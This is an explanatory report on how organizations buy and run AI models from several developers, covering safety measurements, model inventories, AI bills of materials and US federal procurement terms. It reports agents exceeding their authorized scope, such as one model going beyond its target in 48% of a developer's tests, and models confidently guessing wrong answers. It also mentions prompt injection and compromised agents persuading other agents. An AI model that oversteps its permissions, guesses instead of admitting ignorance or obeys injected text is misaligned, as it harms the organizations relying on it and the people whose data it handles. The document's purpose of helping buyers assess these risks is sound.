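# Buying and running many AI models: procurement, safety information and combined risk

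## Why organizations run several AI models and how the models differ in safety

Most companies and public bodies that use artificial intelligence (AI) now use models from several developers at once. A bank might use one developer's model in its customer chat, another's in its programmers' tools, and a third that was added to an office suite it has had for years. These models differ in safety. Some make up answers where others respond that they lack the facts, and some go beyond what the user allowed when a task turns out to be hard. The buyer therefore has to judge both the safety of each model and the combined risk of using them together, which no single developer can test.

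### Models, deployments and agents

The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that are trained on enormous amounts of text and reply to whatever a person or another program sends them. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are families of such models. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training produced) and run the model on their own machines, though the developer may withhold the training data and code.

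A *deployment* is one model doing one job, with specific data, tools and permissions. A *fleet* is all the AI models an organization uses, including those inside products it buys. The same model can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another. An editor can fix its mistake in a draft advertisement in a minute, but a mistake it makes with write access to the payroll can leave people unpaid.

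An *agent* is a model that takes actions through tools, such as editing files or sending messages. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) is a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. In it, 40% of respondents at organizations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling up agents, up from 27% a year before. An agent needs a *harness*, which *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes as the code that feeds the model its instructions and controls which tools it can call. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told Marshall that the harness changes results more than the choice among the leading models does. Kus was talking about quality of work, but if the same holds for safety, a buyer that tests the model without its harness will learn only part of what it needs to know about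 the agent.

When an organization runs several models, a *router* can decide which one handles each request. In one of Marshall's examples, Adobe's marketing agent has a cheap model pick out the relevant context and then sends the prompt to a larger one. Tetrate, a start-up, sells an automatic mode that selects the model for each request. Its co-founder told an industry audience that some customers no longer care which model they get. The co-founder also admitted that Tetrate is not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. An *orchestrator* is a model that divides a task among other models, called *sub-agents*, and collects their reports. With either a router or an orchestrator, sensitive work may go to a model that no employee chose for it.

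### From developer to buyer

The *developer* trains the model. A *cloud host* runs it on its own computers and rents out access. According to the launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offers the model of that name through both its own service and AWS, Amazon's cloud. A *reseller* sells access or licences that come from someone else, and an *integrator* builds the model into a product or into the buyer's systems. The *buyer* is the organization that uses the result. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, develops Gemini and also runs a cloud.

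Companies buy AI models in different ways. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, found that more large companies were buying directly from model developers than in the previous year, typically to get the newest model as soon as it came out. Others buy a finished application and never deal with a model developer. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, a coding product, coordinates models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a notice alongside *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), a bulletin from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. A company that buys Copilot Fusion therefore gets models from two developers in a single purchase.

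Knowledge about safety is split among the parties along the same route. The developer knows the results of its own tests of the model, the integrator knows what instructions and tools it added, and only the buyer knows what data the system will handle.

### How common mixed fleets are

The main figures come from companies with a financial interest in AI. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies on the Global 2000 list. Of these, 81% were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year before. The survey is from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The sample was not random, and the firm acknowledges that it may lean towards companies that are further along with AI. In the firm's 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues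 counted individual models instead of families, and 37% of respondents were using five or more, up from 29% the year before.

Usage records don't depend on executives' memories. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than 1,000 customers and found that 69% of companies use three or more models. Datadog sells software for monitoring such systems, so it benefits when they are complex. The figure also counts models rather than developers, so a company using three versions of GPT could be included.

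Okta, which sells software for managing logins, found from the login records of more than 20,000 organizations that a majority used more than one AI platform by June 2026. Okta groups products by parent company, so GitHub and Microsoft 365 count as one platform. It also leaves out companies that reach models through a cloud host or a central gateway, so it expects the true share to be higher. Its report recommends a neutral identity layer, a product Okta sells.

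The figures on which company leads the market deserve considerable skepticism. Wang and colleagues, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56% in January 2026. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, puts OpenAI's share of business spending on direct access to models at 27% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, and Anthropic's at 40% and then 55%. The two firms measure different things among different companies, so both may be right, but each puts the company it invested in ahead. The count of models per organization is more reliable, because the investors have less to gain from it and the login and usage records are broadly consistent with the survey. It seems safe to say that most large organizations run a mix of models, though the exact share depends on what one counts.

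### Why they do it

The reason buyers give most often for using several models is that different models suit different tasks. In the 2025 interviews, Wang and colleagues heard that Claude was better at fine-grained code completion and Gemini at higher-level system design. They concluded that companies buy from several vendors more because of such differences than to avoid depending on one vendor. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports on a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, which found that the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms at once, partly because companies doubt any one vendor's security and permission controls.

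Price also gives organizations a reason to run several models. For input, OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for GPT-6.2 Astra and $2 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall index at about 15% of the cost per task. Such gaps give a company a reason to send routine work to a cheap model and keep the expensive one for hard cases. Open-weight models are the extreme case, with Menlo Ventures estimating that open-source models account for 19% of usage but 4% of spending.

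Organizations also use models from more than one developer so that if a request to one fails, they can send it to another. Datadog reports that about 5% of requests to models fail in production, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures.

Organizations also acquire many models without choosing them, as part of the applications they buy. Of the $177 billion that businesses spent on using AI by September 2026, Menlo Ventures attributes $77.3 billion to applications, each of which runs on one or more models. For 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) put applications' share at more than half. Buyers often lose track of which models their applications use. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a September survey with 102 respondents, found that 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

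Organizations also keep old models because replacing them takes work. In an October 2026 survey that Marshall describes, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the old model. Organizations therefore tend to run several generations of models as well as models from several developers, and safety can differ as much between generations as between developers.

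### Safety as a profile

A model's *safety profile* is how often it fails in each of several ways. It may state falsehoods, comply with harmful requests, or, when working as an agent, act recklessly, for example by deleting files or entering systems when its task doesn't call for it. A low rate of one kind of failure is little evidence of a low rate of another.

The best-measured case is guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) built a test called AA-Omniscience on the argument that ordinary tests reward guessing: they give credit for right answers and take nothing off for wrong ones, so a model does best by attempting every question. The current version draws its questions from six fields, among them law, health and software engineering, according to the firm's page for the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. There the firm defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

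> incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes the questions the model answered correctly. The rate therefore measures only how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of holding back on the questions it didn't answer correctly.

In autumn 2026 the measured rates ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in late October, and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The Claude and GPT models ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort, where effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends before it answers. The comparison is therefore not exact, and the published figures do not show how much of the gap comes from the setting.

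A model with a high guessing rate can still get most of its answers right. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, which together imply about 65 right answers out of 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
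| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

(Figures are rounded.) Opus 5.5 gets 17 more questions right than Argon and 15 more wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, Opus scores 48 and Argon 46. If a wrong answer loses twice as many, Opus scores about 31 and Argon 44. Which model is safer for a job therefore depends on how much harm an error would do there. The test also measures recall, so all the models may guess less when a system gives them the relevant documents.

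A buyer who relied on overall rankings would miss this. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis' general index in the same bulletin that reported its 59%. The index combines nine evaluations, and AA-Omniscience is only one of them.

Developers' rankings also change over time. In spring 2026, The Decoder reported guessing rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on an earlier version of the test. The testing firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so those rates are not directly comparable with the current ones. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort, and from 4% for Gemini Argon to 11% for the later Gemini Carbon. In both families, the newer model is more capable and guesses more.

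Different tests of the same failing can also give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch-day announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. OpenAI said such changes were fixes to reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 50% for the same model. It uses a different test and calculates the rate only over questions the model failed to get right, which makes the percentage higher. A buyer therefore can't meaningfully compare one developer's 2% with another model's 11% from Artificial Analysis.

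GPT-6 Astra does much better at avoiding reckless action. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its live products, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This is the developer's own test, and the 0% result does not guarantee that the model will stay within scope in a buyer's systems. Taken at face value, though, GPT-6 Astra is excellent at staying within bounds and poor at admitting ignorance, and a single safety grade would hide both facts. A company that has put off replacing GPT-5.6 Sol keeps a model with a very different safety profile under the same brand name.

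### The weakest-link claim

*Fleet risk* means both the expected harm from all deployments together and the chance of at least one severe harm. The *weakest-link claim* holds that the least safe model in a fleet sets the fleet's overall risk. The idea comes from security, where an intruder needs only one unlocked door. An attacker can look for the model most vulnerable to *prompt injection*, text in a document or web page that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. Researchers have also begun to run experiments on models that pass work to one another, where even a careful orchestrator may base a decision on a careless sub-agent's false report. If the claim is right, paying for a safer model in nine of ten deployments does little to reduce fleet risk when the tenth uses an unsafe model.

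Identifying the "least safe" model in a system is difficult because the answer depends on which dimension of safety is being compared. GPT-6 Astra could be the least safe model in a system that answers factual questions and the safest in one that edits files. The model with the worst safety profile may also be used only for routine work, with no access to anything important.

One counterargument is that using a variety of models offers protection. If models from different developers fail on different inputs, one can be used to check another's output, and a flaw in one doesn't affect the rest. A buyer who standardizes on the single safest model loses this protection and risks *common-mode failure*, in which one fault makes many deployments fail together because they share a model or another component. The amount of protection depends on how independent the models' errors are, and models trained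 on much of the same text may well make the same mistakes.

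## Listing every model in use

The buyer needs a list of every model in use, whichever side of the weakest-link argument is right. If the least safe model sets the risk, the buyer has to find it, and if variety protects the buyer, the buyer has to check that the models differ in more than brand name. An unlisted model is also likely to be a poor match for its job, because nobody compared it with the alternatives or decided which data and systems it may access.

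### Where unlisted models hide

Purchased software is probably the largest source of hidden models. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, a law firm's note for customers, says that the main contractor for a multi-vendor AI product often depends on other companies' models that it does not fully control. The customer's audit rights often don't cover those companies. The firm advises customers to map which vendors process their data and where. Such a map reveals many hidden models, but it misses an open-weight model that the seller runs on its own servers, because no other company receives the data.

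Sub-agents are harder to spot because a buyer may approve an agent for its main model and not notice that it passes parts of the work to cheaper ones. Sub-agents start when the main agent calls them and stop when the task ends, so a yearly survey of departments won't find them. The buyer has to look in the agent's configuration and logs. The buyer also has to check a router's settings, which list the models it may choose, and its logs, which show the one it chose. If the seller runs the router, the buyer may not be able to see either.

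An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a personal account has also created a deployment, one that uses company data but has no contract or invoice. Company login records, which Okta uses to count AI platforms, would not show it. Traffic logs from company computers record some of this use, but not what happens on private phones. The buyer has to ask staff about the rest, and they will answer honestly only if they don't expect punishment.

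Even a complete list goes out of date when a developer changes the model behind a name. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, point out in their preliminary monograph *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a single vendor update can change how likely an agent is to do harm, how much of the harm can be undone and how far it spreads. They therefore treat every version change as a reason to validate the agent again. That works only if the buyer knows about the change, which may depend on the contract.

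### What the register records

A usable register has one row for each deployment, not one for each model. A sub-agent gets its own row, and a deployment behind a router needs an entry for every model the router may choose. Each row should give:

- the developer and the exact version, since a brand name such as "GPT" covers models with very different safety profiles;
- the seller, who is often the only party the buyer can hold to anything;
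- the task, and roughly how often the model does it;
- the data the model reads, including whether outsiders can write any of it;
- its permissions, meaning what it can change, send or delete;
- whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how quickly;
- how far harm could spread before someone stops it;
- the components it shares with other deployments.

"Unknown" is a legitimate entry, and more useful than a blank, because it tells the buyer what to ask the seller.

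Nagaraj and Lee offer a way to rate the entries in the list, based on model-risk management, in which banks keep an inventory of the models they rely on and examine the important ones more closely. They rate a single agent on its *autonomy* (the number of steps it takes between human checks), *reversibility* (how far its harm can be undone) and *blast radius* (how much it can reach when it fails). An agent that makes irrevocable payments with little review therefore belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same model.

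For a fleet, Nagaraj and Lee add shared dependency, meaning the model, prompts, tools and credentials an agent has in common with the others. If two agents have the same autonomy and blast radius but different underlying models, they call them "a materially safer pair than two on the same model." Agents that share a model can fail together, for instance after a bad update, which is known as common-mode failure. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this in theorems. They would also put prompt templates, tool definitions and reference documents in the inventory under version control, because a change to any of these can spread in the same way.

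The ratings work well for sorting deployments but much less well for measuring risk. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and say that estimating real ones is largely unsolved, partly because an organization may never have seen a fleet-wide failure. Their register also lacks a column for which agents may send text to which, although their analysis calls for one. Elsewhere in the monograph, they argue that one compromised agent can persuade others to take harmful actions, and that no existing model-risk process measures these connections. A buyer with several agents should add this column.

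### An example with four deployments

A hypothetical organization's register might list four deployments. Deployment A drafts letters. Deployment B is a coding agent with write access to live systems. Deployment C is a cheap open-weight model that tags incoming mail, and Deployment D is a model inside personnel software the organization bought.

| | A: letters | B: coding agent | C: mail tags | D: personnel software |
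|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 100,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| Developer and version | Known | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Seller | The developer | A cloud host | None; the buyer runs it | The software company |
| Data | Customer records | Code and live databases | Mail written by outsiders | Personnel files |
| Permissions | Saves drafts | Changes live systems | Adds tags | Reads files, writes summaries |
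| Human checks | Staff read each letter | Many steps between checks | None for most messages | A manager reads the summary |
| Reversibility | High until the letter goes out | Low for deleted data | High | Low once a manager acts on it |
| Reach of one failure | One customer | Every system it can write to | One message | One employee |
| Shared components | None with B or C | None with A or C | None with A or B | Unknown |

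C handles about 82% of the 607,000 monthly tasks, while B and D together handle just over 1%. An organization that ranked its deployments by use or spending could easily put B near the bottom, although B has the most autonomy and the widest reach and can do irreversible damage. C's row also needs care because, although one wrong tag affects only one message, a systematic mistake could misdirect thousands before anyone noticed.

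D's two unknowns are connected. If D runs on the same model as A, a single bad update could spoil the letters and the personnel summaries on the same day. The buyer can't rule this out by inspecting its own systems, because the software company or its supplier holds the information about which model D uses.

### Machine-readable component lists

Software companies already have the *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable inventory of the parts in a program. When someone finds a flaw in one part, everyone who has the list can check whether they use it. Versions for AI add models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security organization OWASP. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX.

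CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a sample entry for a fictional text-to-speech model. The entry names the publisher and version (2.0) and attaches a model card with an error rate and known limitations. Under "ancestors", it records that the publisher built the model on another one, version 0.9.0, and links to that model's card. An entry like this from D's seller would show the buyer whether D and A share an ancestor. According to Ecma International, CycloneDX can also describe online services, including the kinds of data they handle and which direction the data flows.

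*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the SPDX working group considered 103 candidate fields for models and datasets. The group kept 20 in the part about models and made only five of those compulsory, because it prioritised wide adoption over completeness. The compulsory fields are the supplier, version, purpose, release time and download location, according to ND-CRANE's technical guide, *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*. The supplier need not be the developer, for whom SPDX has a separate field. The fields for autonomy and safety risk assessment are optional, so a seller can meet the minimum without giving any information about how safely the model behaves.

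To try to settle what a buyer can reasonably expect, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum elements that covers a model's name, version, producer, known limitations and the earlier models it came from. It also includes a *hash*, a short code computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. The buyer runs C from a file, so comparing hashes would reveal a silent change. The buyer never holds the files for A and B, and the guidelines let whoever writes the list enter "unknown" for a hash they can't access. They allow the same for the version if the producer doesn't supply one. The group decided against adding an element for a system's autonomy, though it thought this could help in judging the damage from a compromise.

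In practice, the lists are rare and contain little information. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes low adoption to limited awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping lists current, and adds that the competing formats are sometimes incompatible. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Every list contained the required fields, but these are only the minimal structure that the format needs to identify a model. Information on limitations and responsible use was sparse or missing. Some of the gaps may come from the tool, which has to extract facts from loosely written model cards, but a buyer who generated a list for C this way would have the same gaps. Rajbahadur and colleagues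 report that, at one multinational software company, automated lookups could fill 40% of the fields for other companies' models.

However, better tools would not fill in the whole register. A seller writes the component list before the buyer connects the product to anything, so the list can't record the permissions the buyer later grants. It can name the models a router may choose, but not the one that handled a given request. Practitioners interviewed by Rajbahadur and colleagues wanted fields for configuration and deployment, but the working group postponed these to SPDX 3.1 because they were hard to capture. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate of that version for testing in January. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, presented a new section for cloud services but listed the security of AI agents as still planned.

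### The US federal inventory

Unlike a component list, which covers the parts of a product, the US government's inventory lists the jobs AI is used for. Most federal agencies must report their AI "use cases" every year and publish those they can release. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, counts AI embedded in other software, as well as pilots and systems that an agency is still acquiring. That rule is stricter than many companies' practice, and an inventory that followed it would include D.

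Agencies describe the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, and whether it involves personal information that the agency maintains. For deployed uses they class as high-impact, they also answer questions about testing before deployment, monitoring, appeals and a fail-safe. These answers cover much of the register's task and data columns and a little of the reversibility column. OMB also asks agencies to describe any data used to train or evaluate the model and to name the vendor. The form has no field for the developer or the version, though an agency could mention them in a free-text answer. OMB added the vendor question in 2025 and, in the same revision, dropped a question about whether documentation of the model's training was available, according to the news site FedScoop.

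The inventory is large, and its totals are hard to interpret. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, a rise of 105% in a year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives about the same total but a much smaller rise, so the two outlets must have started from different figures for 2024. The agencies' data has also had problems. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined 23 agencies' earlier inventories and told fifteen agencies to add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. The number of use cases also can't be converted into a number of models, because one model may serve hundreds of uses and one use may involve several models.

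Agencies report even less detail about common commercial uses. OMB lets them report twenty kinds of use collectively, unless a particular use is high-impact. *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), the public list from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small federal agency, has an entry for editing images and other public materials. The entry lists the product as "Microsoft 365 apps" and the number of users as 1–100, but there is no column for the model. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in one version of one model, officials could not use such a list to find the agencies that run it.

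A federal agency with the example fleet could put A and C on its collective list, because writing first drafts and sorting incoming email are both among the twenty kinds. Code generation is too, so B might also go there, although the category doesn't address write access to live systems. D would probably need an individual entry, and the agency would name the personnel-software company under "vendor".

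## Procurement rules and contract terms

A register shows a buyer what it doesn't know, such as which model runs inside deployment D, the personnel software. To find out, the buyer needs a seller who has a duty to answer. Procurement rules set out what public buyers should ask for before they sign, and the contract determines what they can enforce afterwards. A rule's effect on safety depends on whether it sets a minimum level of safety or only requires the seller to disclose information, and on whether it covers one purchase or the whole fleet. Most current rules require disclosure about one purchase at a time.

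### What US agencies must request

OMB sets buying rules for most US federal agencies through memoranda. In M-25-22, its general memo on buying AI from April 2025, OMB tells agencies to forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and to write contracts that make it easier to switch suppliers. For high-impact uses, the contract must also let the agency do the testing, monitoring and human oversight that OMB requires in a companion memo, M-25-21. An agency that can't do these things must stop that use or obtain a waiver. OMB requires the agency to test the model but sets no standard the results must meet, such as a maximum failure rate.

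OMB's director added rules for large language models in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, also known as M-26-04, carries out an executive order under which agencies may buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. When an agency invites offers for a language model, it must request at least four things:

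- an acceptable use policy, which usually comes from the developer and separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox.

A developer that already publishes a use policy, a card and a user guide has little more to do to meet OMB's request. OMB describes what cards often contain but doesn't prescribe the contents, so even a card with little detail meets the request.

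An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The optional list includes the vendor's background instructions to the model, the kinds of output its filters block, its use of *red teaming* (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), the methods and results of its bias tests, and the model's scores for honesty and accuracy on ambiguous questions. An agency can also require a vendor that didn't develop the model to disclose the controls it added. These disclosures would tell a buyer much more than the four compulsory ones. However, OMB wants the extra requests to focus on matters "directly relevant" to truthfulness and neutrality. Under the memo, an agency could therefore ask how often a model guesses, but it would struggle to justify asking how often a coding agent deletes files outside its task.

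OMB also says that agencies should, "where practicable", avoid forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's *weights* (its parameters). Most buyers lose little without the weights, because they can learn more about a model's behaviour by testing it. However, they can't compare hashes of the weights to detect a change the vendor hasn't announced.

The agency should identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that it can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It can also use the disclosures to compare offers and reward the safer bidder, but only if it decided to do so before seeing the bids and included suitable evaluation factors in the solicitation.

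In the example fleet, the memo works best for A, which the agency buys directly from the developer, whereas B comes through a cloud host. The rules also cover D, because agencies must request information about models inside other software, but Vought acknowledges that what a reseller or integrator can provide depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The requirements wouldn't apply to C if it had a free, open-source licence, which not every open-weight model has. Even then, OMB expects the agency to set up its own checks before use.

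The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. OMB tells agencies to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending those contracts. The memo applies to each contract separately, and OMB doesn't tell agencies to compare the answers across contracts or to look for models that share a weakness.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through. Its new AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, binds suppliers directly and gives the government more power than the OMB memos do. GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Government Contracts.

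GSA adopted the clause as a *class deviation*, a departure from its own regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. A deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into its regulations, according to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026, memo RGO-2026-01). Officials must use the new terms in new solicitations. They may add them to existing contracts, but only "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the supplier gets something in return. An agency could therefore have the same model under two contracts and receive warnings about it under only one. There is also no common clause for all federal buying. *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports calls for the council that writes the government-wide purchasing rules to set AI standards.

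According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent, a document tool or a similar product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause is automatically removed from the contract if the supplier uses the model only in its own internal systems. New contracts for A and B would clearly fall under the clause. D would too if its summaries count as a material feature of the personnel software, which the seller might dispute. The agency runs C itself without a seller, so it has no contract to put the clause in.

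### Notice of changes and time to test

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the supplier has seven calendar days to tell the government about a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or makes the model's output worse or less truthful. *Guardrails* are the limits that a developer or supplier puts on what a model will do. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and what negative effects it found, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for companies negotiating their own contracts.

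The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so the notice can arrive well after the change. Suppose an update weakens B's guardrails on 1 March and the supplier recognises this on 20 March. The notice is then due by 27 March, when B has done more than 4,000 of its 5,000 monthly tasks with weaker guardrails. A supplier that doesn't measure its guardrails may never identify such a change, and so may never have to report it.

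It is also unclear what counts as a material loss of truthfulness. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more than the earlier Gemini 4 Argon but also gets more questions right. If a supplier moved a government chatbot from Argon to Carbon, it could argue that truthfulness had improved, and an agency worried about wrong answers could argue that it had declined. A buyer can avoid this dispute by naming in the contract the test and the size of change that triggers a notice.

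Under a separate GSA rule, before a supplier retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That is enough time to find common failures but not rare ones. D does 2,000 tasks a month, so an agency that tried a minor version on D's live work for 15 days would see about 1,000 tasks. If the new version fails badly once in 1,000 tasks, and the failures are independent, the agency has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of seeing none. The agency can improve its chances of finding such failures by preparing difficult cases in advance and running them all on the first day.

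These periods shrink when another company controls and retires the model, because the supplier then only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. A supplier that used its full five business days would have left the government 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day trial, but the same delay would leave too little time if the developer gave only a month's notice. OpenAI's evaluation tools were also scheduled to shut down on 30 November, so a customer that tested with them would have had to replace the tools and assess the new model at the same time.

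### Testing, logs and suspension

The most useful term for safety is probably the government's right to run its own automated tests on the system as the supplier has configured it for government users. These tests include the harness, which a developer's test of the model alone leaves out. They may cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. The supplier must make best efforts to provide the necessary interfaces. In the March draft, GSA also reserved the right to keep its tests secret, which would make it harder for a supplier to tune a model to pass them.

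For agents, GSA requires a summary of whatever intermediate steps, sources and routing decisions the system records. Zava quotes the clause's caveat that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary would still help to fill in the register for deployments behind a router. If the supplier lacks a required function when it wins the contract, it may offer an interim method while it makes best efforts to build the function.

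The government may suspend use of the model at any time. An agency could combine this right with its testing right to set its own minimum safety level. For instance, it could suspend B if the agent exceeds its authorized scope in more than one of 200 test tasks. GSA sets no such threshold, so two agencies can hold the same model to different standards, or to none. A suspension under one contract also doesn't apply to the same model under another. If A and D shared a model, the agency would have to find that out and act on both contracts.

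The supplier must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The clause is mainly about protecting government data, so these reports are more likely to concern mishandled data than problems with a model's behaviour. Those problems fall under the change notice, which has a longer deadline.

GSA can remove a product for supply-chain risks as well as for its behaviour. Koses includes a separate clause under which the government monitors these risks throughout a contract. If the government finds a risk it cannot reasonably mitigate, it can remove the product, decline to extend the contract, or end the contract.

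### Which suppliers the duties reach

Contracts reach the companies behind the seller through *flowdown*, a duty that the main supplier must pass on to its own suppliers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that GSA, in its June draft, wanted the duties to flow through the entire supply chain, to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no direct contract with the government. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called these duties unworkable for the developers of open-weight models. A supplier can download such a model without contacting its developer, who has no reason to accept the government's terms. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and releases models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

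GSA largely accepted that argument. The final clause extends the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main supplier remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must make best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. It can use their attestations and records of its own checks to show compliance.

Whether the duties apply to the developer of D's model therefore depends on where the model runs. If the personnel-software company sends files to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the clause applies to it. If the company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer sees no data and has no duties. This gap matters less than it may seem, because the developer can't silently change a model the company has already downloaded. The company decides when to update its copy, and the clause applies to the company.

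The developer of a *fully open model* publishes its architecture, code, and training and testing datasets as well as its parameters. Under GSA's terms, a main supplier need not pass on requirements about foreign origin, ownership or control when it uses a fully open model or an open-source component, but this exception does not cover models that are only open-weight. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can search published training data for signs of tampering, while a hidden behaviour can be very hard to find from the parameters alone. But a fully open model may still obey injected instructions or guess at answers as often as any other model.

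### How the clause changed, and who objected

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It already included the seven-day notice, the 30- and 15-day trial periods and the right to test, but other terms changed considerably before the final version. GSA published a second draft on 17 June and asked for comments before deciding how to put the clause into force (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026).

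| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI systems in general, including those a contractor uses to do the work | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys, including those in document and productivity tools |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening based on risk | Requirements on origin and control, with no flowdown for fully open models or open-source components |
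| Companies in the supply chain | Main supplier answers for every AI provider | Duties reach companies according to their role | Duties reach subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
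| 72-hour notice | Security incidents | Not compared here | Material violations of the clause |

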